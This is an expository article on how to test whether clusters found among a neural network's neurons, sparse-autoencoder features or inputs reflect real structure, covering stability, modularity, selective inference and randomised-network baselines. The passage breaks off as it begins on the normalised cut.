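# Validating clustering-based summaries of neural network internals

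## What a clustering of a network's internals claims

A clustering-based summary of a neural network sorts the network's parts, or the inputs it processes, into groups and gives each group a role, such as handling programming or grammar. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks work inside, make these summaries because a modern network has too many parts to inspect one by one. The groups come from a clustering algorithm, a procedure that puts similar or strongly connected items together. Most such algorithms return groups whether or not the data contain any. For example, k-means returns twelve clusters from random noise if the number of clusters is set to twelve. A clustering-based summary therefore needs evidence beyond the clusters themselves, and the kind of evidence depends on what the summary claims.

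### Neurons, activations and features

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by adjustable numbers (the weights), adds up the results and passes on a new list. A neuron computes one entry of that list, and its activation is the number it outputs on a given input. "Activation" can also mean the whole list, or vector, for a layer. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that reduce the network's errors. In convolutional networks, which process images, the same small filter runs over every position in the image, and researchers count the whole resulting channel as one neuron.

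Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next token. Their neurons sit in blocks that alternate with attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers.

Neurons make awkward units of study, because many of them respond to a mixture of unrelated inputs. One neuron in a well-known image classifier responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find cleaner units. It is a small second network, trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of coefficients f₁, …, fₘ, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector as

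x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ,

where each dᵢ is a fixed direction in activation space and b is a constant. Training lowers the sum ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of non-zero coefficients), so the SAE pays for errors of reconstruction and also for every direction it uses. A feature is one entry in this dictionary: a direction, together with the inputs on which its coefficient is above zero. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, worked with an SAE that has about 16,000 features for one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2b, of which 41 are active at a time on average.

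The SAE method assumes that a network represents each concept as a single direction, adds the directions together and uses only a few at once. Where this is false, some features will be products of the SAE rather than the network, and a clustering of features will have the same problem. Features have also not replaced neurons as a unit of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a language model's computations as sparsely as SAE features do. SAEs are still widely used, and Neuronpedia, an online catalogue, lists them for recent open models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

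Researchers cluster neurons, features and inputs. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, sorted the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B into thousands of clusters. One consists of six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Li and colleagues divided SAE features into two or three "lobes", one of them active mainly on code and mathematics. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, found 510 clusters among 780,000 tokens, each taken with the text before it, based on how the very small model Pythia-14M responds to them. One cluster contains endings such as the "'ve" in "I've", and another contains the exponent 2 in mathematical expressions.

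### From items to labels

After choosing the items, the analyst needs a numerical measure of how similar any two of them are. For neurons, this measure can be based on weights. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) treated two neurons in neighbouring layers as close when the weight between them had a large absolute value. The analyst can also run the network on many inputs and treat two neurons as similar when their activations rise and fall together. For features, the analyst can use the angle between their directions, usually expressed as its cosine, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Another option is co-occurrence, which is how often two features are active in the same stretch of text.

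Raw co-occurrence counts mislead because two items that are active almost everywhere will often coincide even if they are unrelated. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this when counting how often pairs of neurons were influential together. For each of ten million prompts, they estimated every neuron's influence on the model's top prediction by multiplying its activation by the gradient of that prediction's log-probability, and kept the five most influential neurons in each layer. They then counted how often two neurons were selected for the same prompt and converted the count to a z-score, which measures how many standard deviations the count lies above what the neurons' separate frequencies would produce by chance.

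*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used gradients to measure how a network handles each input. The gradient for one prediction gives, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight moved slightly. If two gradients point the same way, the two predictions probably rely on the same parts of the network. Gordon and colleagues instead estimated how each attention head would respond if a given token in its context became slightly more common in the training data.

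The choice of similarity measure can determine which clusters appear. Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, described each SAE feature of the small language model GPT-2 Small by a graph of the tokens that appear together near its strong activations. Clustering these graphs gave families of punctuation-heavy patterns, scripts and code-like templates. Clustering the same features by the angle between their directions did not recover these families. The study is a proof of concept on synthetic text, but the result is probably not unique to it, because choosing a similarity measure means deciding what makes two items belong together.

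The k-means algorithm requires the number of clusters, k, to be chosen in advance and begins with k provisional centres. It assigns every item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its items, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. The result depends on the starting centres, so a new random seed can give different clusters.

Hierarchical clustering usually starts with each item in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until one remains. The merges form a tree, which the analyst cuts at some height to get a partition.

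Spectral clustering treats the items as nodes in a graph and weights the edge between two items by their similarity. It computes a few eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph, which give each item a short list of coordinates. Strongly connected items get nearby coordinates, and k-means then groups the items by these coordinates.

Community detection also starts from a graph, but looks for groups whose internal edges are heavier than some standard. Shilov and colleagues used the Leiden algorithm with a resolution parameter γ, where a group improves the score only if the average edge weight between its members exceeds γ. A larger γ therefore gives smaller, tighter groups.

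Density-based clustering finds regions where items are close together. DBSCAN, the best-known method, groups items that have enough neighbours within a fixed radius and labels items in sparse regions as noise. Unlike k-means, it can return no clusters at all, but that result depends on the radius the analyst chose.

In most of these methods, the analyst chooses the number of clusters or a parameter that controls it, and Michaud and colleagues say it is unclear beforehand which number to use. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how this choice changes a summary. With 10 modules, the neurons of the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct are grouped into one large module for "Algorithmic Programming", one for writing, and others. With 20, the programming module splits into several, including one for code analysis and debugging, and the writing module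 splits into creative, formal and professional writing. The paper describes this as zooming in on a hierarchy inside the model. That may be right, but narrower clusters will get narrower labels even where the items vary smoothly.

Last, a person or, often now, a language model names the clusters. The names turn a list of which item went where into a statement about the network. Shilov and colleagues gave gpt-5.6-terra up to 100 prompts for each cluster, with the predictions before and after removing the cluster's neurons, and had it pick one of eight classes. They warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

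| Study | Items | Similarity | Algorithm | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filan and colleagues | Neurons | Weights | Spectral clustering | 12 |
| Shilov and colleagues | Neurons | Joint influence on predictions | Leiden community detection | Thousands, pooled from six resolutions |
| Li and colleagues | SAE features | Activity in the same 256 tokens | Spectral clustering | 2 or 3 |
| Michaud and colleagues | 10,000 next-token predictions | Gradients | Spectral clustering | 400, among other settings |
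| Gordon and colleagues | 780,000 tokens in context | Responses of attention heads | Search for well-connected sets in a graph | 510 |

### Three meanings of "real"

Some clusterings make no claim about the network. In *What are the true clusters?*, Hennig (2015) separates realist aims, which seek structure that exists apart from the analysis, from constructive aims, such as splitting a market into segments that a sales team can use. An analyst who clusters 16,000 features so that a colleague can browse them has a constructive aim and need not show that the groups exist apart from the analysis. A paper that reports functional modules inside a language model has a realist aim. Even then, Hennig argues, there is no single definition of a true cluster, and the properties we want clusters to have can conflict. For example, a dense, connected region may be so long that points at its two ends are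 very far apart. Stability is also often easier to get with fewer clusters, while keeping each cluster homogeneous may require more.

When researchers say that clusters in a neural network are real, they usually mean that the data have gaps or dense regions, that the same groups appear when someone repeats the analysis, or that the groups have distinct functions in the network. Each claim can be true without the others, but papers easily conflate them, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for all three.

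Data can have clear gaps and still be grouped differently from sample to sample. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) gives an example in which the data form four well-separated clouds of points, like the corners of a square. With k = 2, a clustering algorithm may pair the top clouds and the bottom clouds on one sample, and the left and right clouds on the next. With k = 5, it has to split one of the clouds, and which one it splits varies with the sample. Gaps also do not guarantee that the groups have distinct functions. If the points are neurons whose outputs the next layer multiplies by zero, deleting all four clouds would not change any prediction.

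With k = 2, k-means cuts a single long, cigar-shaped cloud of points across the middle even if the cloud has no gap, and given enough data it makes the cut in almost the same place every time. Von Luxburg describes the general result for an idealised k-means that always finds the best possible centres. If one set of centres is strictly better than every other, the algorithm converges on the same partition in sample after sample, whether or not k matches the number of clusters in the data. This fails only when several solutions are equally good, which happens mostly when the data are symmetrical, and real data rarely are. The actual algorithm can stop short of the best solution, so it follows this result less closely. Still, the same groups can recur across samples with no gap between them, and the neurons on either side of the cut may all do the same job.

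A real distinction can also exist without producing separate clusters. Hennig points out that men and women are a real division of humankind, yet their answers to an attitude survey may not differ significantly, let alone form separate clusters. Similarly, a set of neurons could perform one function together while their activations are scattered through a continuous cloud. Clustering those activations would then fail to separate these neurons from the rest, whatever the random seed.

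The six neurons for "an" come close to this situation in a real model, at least in terms of repetition. Shilov and colleagues tested them on 8,000 prompts that end in "an". They measured the effect in KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical. Removing the six neurons shifted the model's next-token distribution by a median of 4.99, while removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. Keeping the six, along with four neurons that are influential on many prompts, and removing the other 86,006 in the same layers shifted the distribution by a median of only 0.053. These results are strong evidence that the cluster does something specific.

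This result does not show that a second analysis would find the same cluster. The same study reports that its method is sensitive to the data used to build the graph and to the resolution. Clusters from any single resolution explain at least one layer's contribution on at most 5.7% of new prompts, compared with 10.3% for clusters pooled from all six resolutions, so each resolution misses clusters that others find. The study also does not establish exactly which neurons belong in the cluster. On a sample of prompts where the cluster passes the tests, two of its six neurons preserved the prediction almost as well as all six, with a mean divergence of 0.07 against 0.06.

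### Scoring the agreement of two partitions

Testing whether groups return in another run requires a score for how well two partitions agree. Clusters cannot be matched by number, since cluster 3 in one run may be cluster 7 in the next. The Rand index compares pairs of items instead. Two partitions agree on a pair if both put the items together or both keep them apart, and the index is the share of pairs on which they agree. The index can be high by chance, because random partitions also agree on many pairs, especially when there are many small clusters and almost every pair is apart in both.

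The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for this:

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E).

Here S is the number of pairs of items that share a cluster in both partitions. E is the expected value of S when items are assigned at random to clusters of the same sizes. M is the average of the number of pairs that share a cluster in the first partition and the number that do in the second. Identical partitions score 1, random ones score 0 on average, and a negative score means less agreement than expected by chance.

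Suppose one run splits six items into {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, and another splits them into {1,2,4} and {3,5,6}. Six items make 15 pairs. Each partition puts six pairs together, three in each cluster, so M = 6. Only the pairs 1–2 and 5–6 are together in both, so S = 2. The number expected by chance is E = 6 × 6 / 15 = 2.4. The ARI is therefore (2 − 2.4) / (6 − 2.4), or about −0.11.

The score is low even though items 1, 2, 5 and 6 kept their group, because four out of six is the worst possible result. There are only ten ways to split six items into two groups of three. One is the original, and each of the other nine swaps one item from each group, leaving four in place. The ten scores, one of 1 and nine of −0.11, average to 0, as they should.

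The same proportions give a slightly higher ARI when there are more items. If 600 items fall into two clusters of 300 and two-thirds of each cluster stay together, the ARI is 0.11; if nine-tenths stay, it is 0.64. An ARI of 0.64 therefore does not mean that 64% of the items kept their place. The ARI is also computed from the partitions alone, not the data, so two runs that cut the cigar-shaped cloud at the same point score a perfect 1.

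## Mathematical results on what clustering can show

### Clusters in data that have none

A standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, has one peak and no gap. If we draw 100 numbers from it, k-means with k = 2 splits them close to 0, because that split leaves the least variation within the two groups. The upper half of the curve has a mean of √(2/π), about 0.80, and the lower half has a mean of −0.80. Replacing every number with the mean of its half keeps 2/π of the variance, so the split "explains" about 64% of it. Four clusters explain 88%, and ten explain 98%. These percentages measure how closely a few centres approximate the data, so they can be high even for a smooth curve with no gaps.

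A significance test looks even more convincing. The t statistic is the difference between two group means divided by its standard error, and a value above 2 usually counts as significant. Each half of the curve has a standard deviation of about 0.60, so with 50 points in each half

t = 1.60 / (0.60 × √(1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 13.

The textbook p-value for this t is about 10⁻²³, even though all 100 numbers came from the same distribution. The t-test is valid only if the analyst fixed the groups before looking at the numbers. Here k-means put the high numbers in one group and the low numbers in the other, so the means had to differ. More data makes the problem worse, because t grows with the square root of the sample size and reaches about 130 with 10,000 points.

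### Valid tests after clustering

The test also fails if we cluster half of the items, assign the other half to the resulting clusters and test only the second half, as Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) showed in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*. A new item joins the cluster with higher values because its own value is high, so the groups still depend on the data being tested. In their simulations on data without clusters, the test rejected the null hypothesis far too often.

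Their own remedy, selective inference, keeps all the data and changes what the observed difference is up against. An ordinary p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true means are equal. The selective p-value is the same probability among only those datasets on which the algorithm returns the same two clusters. To calculate it, Gao and colleagues slide the two clusters together or apart along the line between their means and leave everything else in place. They record the set S of distances at which the algorithm still finds both clusters. The p-value is then

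p = P(D ≥ observed distance, given that D lies in S),

where D is the distance that chance would produce between two groups fixed in advance.

In the split bell curve, suppose the points nearest the cut lie 0.0125 from it on either side, which is typical for 100 points. Sliding the halves together by more than 0.025 moves those points across the cut, and k-means no longer returns the same halves. The test therefore compares the observed difference of 1.596 only with differences above 1.571. This raises the p-value from 10⁻²³ to about 0.37, which is no evidence of a difference.

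This test assumes independent, normally distributed measurements with a known variance. If the analyst estimates the variance from the data, real clusters inflate the estimate and the test may miss them. Chen and Gao (2026), in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*, removed the need to know the variances and correlations. In their simulations, the ordinary test rejected a true null hypothesis in 85% to 100% of runs, while theirs kept to the intended error rate. Their test still requires independent, normally distributed observations. Network activations often violate both conditions, since tokens from one text depend on each other and an SAE coefficient is zero on most inputs.

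Rejecting the null hypothesis that two clusters have equal means does not show that the data contain distinct clusters. If items are spread evenly along a line, the two ends have different means, and a valid test will detect this with enough data even though the line has no gap.

Splitting can work if it divides each measurement instead of the set of items, which data thinning does by adding noise. If x is normal with known variance σ² and z is independent normal noise with mean 0 and the same variance, then x + z and x − z are independent. The analyst clusters the items on the first part and tests them on the second. Each part is noisier than the original, so faint clusters may disappear, and the method again requires knowing the variance. Chen and Gao cite a proof that no method can split a single multivariate normal observation into independent parts when its covariance is unknown.

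Clusters of neurons or features are easier to check, because a researcher can run the network on new text and see whether neurons that rose and fell together on the first text also do so on the second. The two sets of text must be separate, and neurons spread along a continuum will still pass this check. Clusters of inputs cannot be checked this way, because running a fixed network again on the same token in the same context gives the same activations.

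### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

None of this would be necessary if some algorithm were right about clusters in general. Kleinberg, in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered any rule that turns the distances between items into a partition, and stated three properties that such a rule might reasonably have:

- **Scale-Invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same positive number does not change the partition.
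- **Richness:** for every possible partition, some set of distances produces it.
- **Consistency:** if distances within clusters shrink and distances between clusters grow, the partition stays the same.

Kleinberg proved that no clustering rule has all three properties. The core of the argument needs only two partitions, one that puts all items together and one that divides them into groups A and B. By Richness, some distances produce a single cluster. By Consistency, the answer remains a single cluster however much we shrink those distances, so we can shrink them until A and B are each extremely tight compared with the space between them. By Scale-Invariance, the answer is still one cluster after we multiply all the distances by a large number. But Richness also provides distances that produce A and B as separate clusters. We can reach the same enlarged distances by tightening those two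 groups and moving them apart, so by Consistency the answer must be two clusters, which contradicts the earlier answer of one cluster.

The theorem rules out a universal clustering rule of this kind, but it does not imply that data never have clusters or that all partitions are equally good. Kleinberg also showed that any two of the properties are compatible, using single linkage, which repeatedly joins the two clusters with the closest pair of points. Stopping at k clusters violates only Richness, stopping at a fixed distance violates only Scale-Invariance, and stopping at a fixed fraction of the largest distance violates only Consistency. Analysts therefore cannot avoid making some choice of this sort. The k-means method violates Richness by fixing k, and it also violates Consistency. With k = 2, for example, if a large loose cluster tightens into two compact halves, the best two centres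 may move to those halves and leave a small neighbouring cluster without its own centre.

The usual reply is that Consistency is too strong a requirement. In *Measures of Clustering Quality*, Ackerman and Ben-David give an example in which six clusters move until they form three obvious groups. The six-cluster partition is no worse than before, but the three-cluster partition is now better. They therefore apply the axioms to measures that score partitions instead of to clustering algorithms. Their version of Consistency requires only that such a change does not lower the partition's score, and several natural measures satisfy all three axioms. Kleinberg had already found that the contradiction disappears if the new partition may be either a subdivision or a merger of the old one.

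Hierarchical clustering also avoids the impossibility. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* that infinitely many methods satisfy the hierarchical versions of the axioms, because a tree can keep the old cluster and add the new ones inside it. These methods can differ on much of the tree, but any finite number of them share a common core of sufficiently well-separated clusters. *Possibility results for graph clustering* (2018) extends the impossibility to any connected graph with at least three nodes and proposes a new consistency axiom to avoid it.

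Relaxing an axiom makes it possible for a clustering method to satisfy the resulting set, but it does not identify one correct method. An analyst who reports a flat partition of a network's features still has to justify the number of clusters.

### Choosing the number of clusters

The silhouette score compares each item's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster:

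s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i)).

Here a(i) is the average distance from item i to the other members of its cluster, and b(i) is the smallest average distance from item i to the members of any other cluster. A score near 1 means that the item is much closer to its own cluster than to any other, and a negative score means that it is closer to another cluster. The analyst tries several values of k and picks the one with the highest average score.

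This rule assumes compact clusters, so long or ring-shaped ones score badly even when wide gaps separate them. It also cannot return one cluster, because b(i) is undefined without a second cluster. Splitting the bell curve in half gives an average silhouette of about 0.55, and by a common rule of thumb, values from 0.51 to 0.70 indicate reasonable structure.

The gap statistic, which Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie introduced in 2001, adds a null baseline. Let W(k) be the sum of squared distances from items to their cluster centres. W(k) falls as k rises whether or not clusters exist, so the method measures how much further it falls than in data without clusters:

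Gap(k) = E[log W₀(k)] − log W(k),

where W₀(k) comes from points scattered evenly over the range of the data, and E is the average over many such scatters. The analyst takes the smallest k for which Gap(k) is at least Gap(k + 1) minus an allowance for simulation error. Since k = 1 is a permitted value, the method can return "one cluster".

The gap statistic reports one cluster for the bell curve. Cutting the baseline, an even scatter, in two removes 75% of its variance, while cutting the bell curve removes only 64%, so Gap(2) is lower than Gap(1). This answer depends on the baseline having the right shape. If a normal cloud is three times as long as it is wide and lies diagonally across the axes, the range of the data is a square. Cutting an even scatter over that square in two removes 37.5% of its variance, but cutting the cloud across its length removes 57%, so the method reports at least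 two clusters. A version of the gap statistic that rotates the box to follow the cloud avoids this error. Cutting an even scatter in the rotated box removes 67.5% of its variance, more than the 57% for the cloud, so this version reports one cluster.

Spectral clustering has its own rule for choosing the number of clusters k, called the eigengap. Let W be the matrix of similarities between items and D the diagonal matrix of its row sums. Let λ₁ = 0 ≤ λ₂ ≤ … be the eigenvalues of I − D⁻¹W. If the similarity graph consists of k disconnected pieces, exactly k eigenvalues are 0. Weak links between the pieces raise most of these slightly, so the rule is to choose k such that λ₁ to λₖ are close to 0 and λₖ₊₁ is clearly larger.

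*A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) applies the eigengap rule to samples from four normal distributions. There is a clear gap after the fourth eigenvalue when the groups are well separated, a smaller one when they blur, and none when they overlap heavily. The result also depends on how the graph is built. If each item connects to too few neighbours, the graph may break into pieces, and the eigengap then indicates the number of pieces.

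The eigengap rule can return one cluster if the largest gap between eigenvalues comes directly after λ₁. *Interpreting Economic Complexity* (2017) reports this result for graphs of national exports, British regional industries and American occupations, but warns that the rule usually works well only when clusters are pronounced. The rule can fail on continuous data. In a long chain where each item connects only to the next, the first eigenvalues are roughly in the proportions 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16. Each gap is larger than the one before, so the position of the largest gap depends on how many eigenvalues the analyst computes.

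### Modularity and random graphs

Community detection often avoids choosing k by searching for the partition with the highest modularity,

Q = Σₛ [ lₛ/L − (dₛ/2L)² ].

L is the number of links in the graph, lₛ is the number inside group s, and dₛ is the number of link ends attached to its nodes. The first term is the share of links that fall inside the group. The second is the share expected if the links were rewired at random while every node kept its number of links. A single group containing the whole graph scores 0, so the search returns "one community" only if it finds no partition above 0.

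A search for a high-modularity division of a random graph nearly always finds one. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, studied graphs in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link. With 200 nodes and a 2% chance, a random division into seven equal groups has about 8 links inside each group. But there are so many possible divisions that typically at least one has about 36. Its modularity is 7 × 36/400 − 1/7, or roughly 0.49. Values above 0.3 or 0.4 usually count as a clear sign of communities, so this graph would appear to have them even though its links are random.

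The effect is strongest in sparse graphs. Guimerà and colleagues derive an approximation for the maximum modularity, Q, of a random graph with S nodes and an average of c links per node. It is about (1 − 2/√S)(2/c)^(2/3), which falls as c rises. No single threshold for Q can therefore suit all graphs, and they argue that researchers should always compare a graph's modularity with that of a random graph. Even then, a low score does not rule out groups, because some real groups are too faint for any method to detect.

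A partition with high modularity can also merge groups that are clearly separate. In *Resolution limit in community detection*, Fortunato and Barthélemy arranged 30 groups of five nodes in a ring. Every node links to all others in its group, and one link joins each group to the next. The natural partition into 30 groups has Q = 0.876, but merging neighbouring groups into 15 pairs gives 0.888, so maximizing modularity favours the pairs. In a ring of only 20 such groups, the natural partition has the higher Q, so whether two groups merge depends on how many others the graph contains. In general, maximizing modularity can miss groups with fewer than about √(L/2) internal links, where L is the total number of links in the graph, and can miss larger groups if many links connect them.

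A resolution parameter shifts this limit but does not remove it. Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues, in *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach*, studied one such method and found no principle for setting the parameter in advance. They also doubt that a single setting can find all communities when their sizes vary widely. With the parameter γ that Shilov and colleagues used on Llama's neurons, however, adding links elsewhere in the graph does not affect whether two groups merge. The team pooled clusters from six values of γ, which is a reasonable way to handle groups of different sizes but does not show that any of the groups arose by more than chance.

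### What stability measures

Researchers often choose k by stability because they expect a wrong k to give results that change from sample to sample, as happens with the four clouds at the corners of a square. Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál tested this reasoning mathematically in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*. They define instability as the expected share of pairs of points that are grouped together in one sample's partition but separated in another's. They also proved the convergence result already described for idealised k-means, which applies to other algorithms that minimise an objective function as well.

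The proof uses the fact that, in a large sample, a partition's clustering objective is close to its value in the whole population. The partition that minimizes the objective in the sample is therefore nearly the best for the population. If only one partition is best for the population, the sample's partition must resemble it, so two large samples lead to nearly the same partition. The proof does not assume that there are gaps between clusters or that the number of clusters is correct.

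Points spread evenly between 0 and 1 have no clusters, but k-means is stable on them for every k because it has a unique best solution, which divides the interval into k equal pieces. Ben-David and colleagues also consider points spread evenly over two intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16. With k = 3, splitting the left interval is as good as splitting the right one, so the result is unstable. Moving a little weight from one interval to the other makes one solution better, and k = 3 becomes stable even though the data still have two clusters. Ben-David and colleagues proved instability only for certain symmetrical cases. A follow-up, *Stability of K-Means Clustering*, showed that for distributions over finitely many points, stability depends only on the number of best solutions.

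On the elongated normal cloud from the gap-statistic example, which has a variance of 9 along its length and 1 across its width, the actual algorithm behaves like the idealised one. Cutting the cloud across the middle leaves 43% of the total variance inside the two clusters, while cutting it lengthwise leaves 94%, so the best solution is unique. A k-means run that starts with a tilted cut through the centre soon straightens it, because each round reduces the tilt about ninefold. The cuts from two independent samples of 100 points assign about 7% of the cloud to different clusters. With samples of 10,000, this falls below 1%, and the ARI is about 0.97. That score is nearly perfect even though the cut runs through the densest part of a single cloud, so high stability doesn't show that the clusters are separate. The same caution applies to the measured stability of SAE features.

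von Luxburg later argued that the theorem is too pessimistic about k-means in practice, because the actual algorithm can stop at a solution that is only locally best. Take two well-separated normal distributions on a line, with starting centres in both. With k = 2, the algorithm reliably finds them. With k = 3, it splits one of them, and random starting centres decide which, with a probability of about one half each. Instability across seeds can then reveal that k is too large. If k is too small, the result may be stable or unstable, depending on details of the data.

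In finite samples, instability shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but it is higher for a given n when the boundaries run through dense regions, because a small shift then moves more points to the other side. Instability is better evidence against a partition than stability is for it. Ben-David (2008) proved that instability cannot be high unless many points lie near the boundaries, but also gave counterexamples to the reverse claim. A boundary can pass through a dense region and remain stable if the centres vary only parallel to it. Von Luxburg considers those examples artificial and expects stable boundaries to run mostly through sparse regions in practice. However, the elongated cloud also has a stable boundary through a dense region once the sample is large, and it is not an artificial example.

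Even the favourable results apply only when the data have a small number of compact clusters, on the order of 10 rather than 100. Michaud and colleagues used 400 clusters and Shilov and colleagues used thousands, both far outside that range. With so many clusters, the boundary between any two has almost no effect on the overall stability score.

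## Comparisons with shuffled networks and permuted labels

Stable partitions, high modularity and tiny p-values can all come from data without clusters. A score is hard to judge until we know what the same analysis gives when the claimed structure is absent. We can calculate this for a bell curve or a simple random graph, but there is no such formula for a trained network. Researchers instead randomise the network or its cluster labels many times and compare the results with the original.

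### The permutation test

The analyst chooses a score for how well the network divides into clusters and computes it for the real network. They then make B randomised copies and compute the same score for each. If r copies score at least as well as the real network, the p-value is

p = (r + 1) / (B + 1).

Under the null hypothesis, the real network differs from its B copies only by chance. It is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in a joint ranking, so its chance of ranking in the top r + 1 is (r + 1)/(B + 1). With 50 copies, the p-value cannot fall below 1/51, or about 0.02, however much better the real network scores. The minimum is about 0.01 with 100 copies and 0.003 with 320.

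Many papers also give the network's z-score relative to the copies. Converting a large z-score into a probability requires assuming that the copies' scores follow a normal distribution far beyond the sampled range. A z-score can also be large when the network's score is very close to the copies' average, if the copies' scores are almost identical.

The ranking argument requires every copy to go through the whole analysis, including the search for clusters. *The modular organization of human anatomical brain networks* (2016) skipped the search in its random comparisons. It kept the brain network and the sizes of its modules, reassigned regions to modules at random 10,000 times, and counted a module as significant if its contribution to modularity exceeded the 99th percentile of the random values. But the algorithm had already searched for modules with high modularity, which favored them over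 random groups. For the same reason, the best groups in the random graphs of Guimerà and colleagues would easily pass this test.

### What each null baseline preserves

A null baseline keeps some properties of the original and randomises the rest, so a result that beats it is not explained by the preserved properties alone. *How (not) to assess the importance of correlations* (2013), a paper on recordings of brain activity, describes the general method of fixing a few chosen statistics at their measured values and making the data otherwise as random as possible. In the simplest version, every neuron fires independently at its measured rate.

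**Fresh random weights** preserve only the architecture. A difference from this baseline shows that training changed something, but the change may be trivial. For example, training usually makes some weights much larger than others, and that alone can affect a clustering score. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with human brain responses, treats random-weight models as a matched reference and explicitly not as a permutation null. Comparing trained models with this reference shows how much training adds beyond the architecture, the tokenizer and the fitted readout.

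**Shuffling the weights** within each layer preserves their values but not their positions. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025), for example, uses randomly permuted weight matrices to normalise its clustering scores. Shuffling individual weights also makes neurons more alike, because a neuron with many strong connections loses most of them. Moving whole columns of a weight matrix disturbs less, because each neuron keeps its incoming weights and receives another neuron's outgoing weights. *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?* (2026) proves that this preserves the length of every row and the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. It also notes that some permutations, such as swapping two duplicate neurons, leave the network's function unchanged, so researchers should check that a randomised copy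 behaves differently from the original.

Another option is to rewire a network while keeping each neuron's number of connections the same. The choice of random baseline can change the conclusion. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026), networks wired according to a map of brain connections seemed to have an advantage over random graphs that matched only global statistics. The advantage disappeared against graphs that also preserved each neuron's incoming and outgoing connection counts. This held for five rewired graphs with three seeds each. The formula for modularity includes a similar baseline, and *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applies modularity to neural networks, but this baseline does not correct for searching over many possible clusterings.

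**Permuted labels** preserve the items and the cluster sizes but break any link between the clusters and a second description of the items, such as human categories. This is a fair test if the clusters were found without using the second description. Passing it shows that the two are related, even if the clusters are not separate. A similar baseline uses random groups of matching sizes. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) selected 13 clusters of SAE features from Gemma-2-9B whose activations seemed to form a simple geometric shape. Only three random groups passed the same screening. This favours the real clusters, but the screening alone does not exclude chance groups.

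**Surrogates with the same covariance** are points drawn from a normal distribution with the same variances and correlations as the data. They keep the data's overall stretch and tilt but have no gaps or separate dense regions. Among these baselines, they come closest to testing whether the data has clusters. But data without clusters can still differ from them if its distribution is not normal.

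### Randomised networks as a general test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research should use such comparisons routinely. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis without correction for multiple comparisons showed regions of apparent brain activity. The paper collects similar results from AI, including seemingly interpretable features that SAEs find in transformers with random weights.

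The paper's proposed test works for any method that produces an explanation and any score for how well the explanation fits. The researcher runs the method on the trained network and on B randomised networks, scores every result and applies the formula above. The randomised networks can have entirely new weights, new weights in one block only, or be partly trained versions of the same network. The researcher can also rotate the activations at random or shuffle the labels. These baselines rule out different alternative explanations, so the paper asks researchers to report which one they used. The test is valid for any B, and 20 randomised networks are enough to get a p-value below 0.05.

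The paper tries the test on probes, simple models trained to read a property off a network's activations, with 100 randomised networks per experiment. In the first experiment, probes used the activations of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random networks. The other layers may still contain this information, because much of it is already in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens, and survives a pass through random layers.

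A third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m, a small language model. Here the randomised networks kept the trained embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained model's final layers were about 25 standard deviations above the random baseline. A comparison only against guessing would have attributed to the model's layers information that was already in its embeddings.

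The same problem applies to clustering, although none of these experiments involves it. Words with similar embeddings may form groups even in a random network, in which case the groups are little evidence of what the later layers learned. The paper calls the test a low bar because several incompatible explanations can all beat the random networks. In its example, a network has two internal nodes that both copy the input, and its output is on if either node is on. Either node alone reproduces the output, so an analyst could name either one as the mechanism. Similarly, two very different partitions of a network can both beat every shuffle.

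### The normalised cut

Filan and colleagues had already applied a test of this kind to neurons. Using the absolute weights between neurons as link strengths, they scored partitions by the normalised cut, or n-cut:

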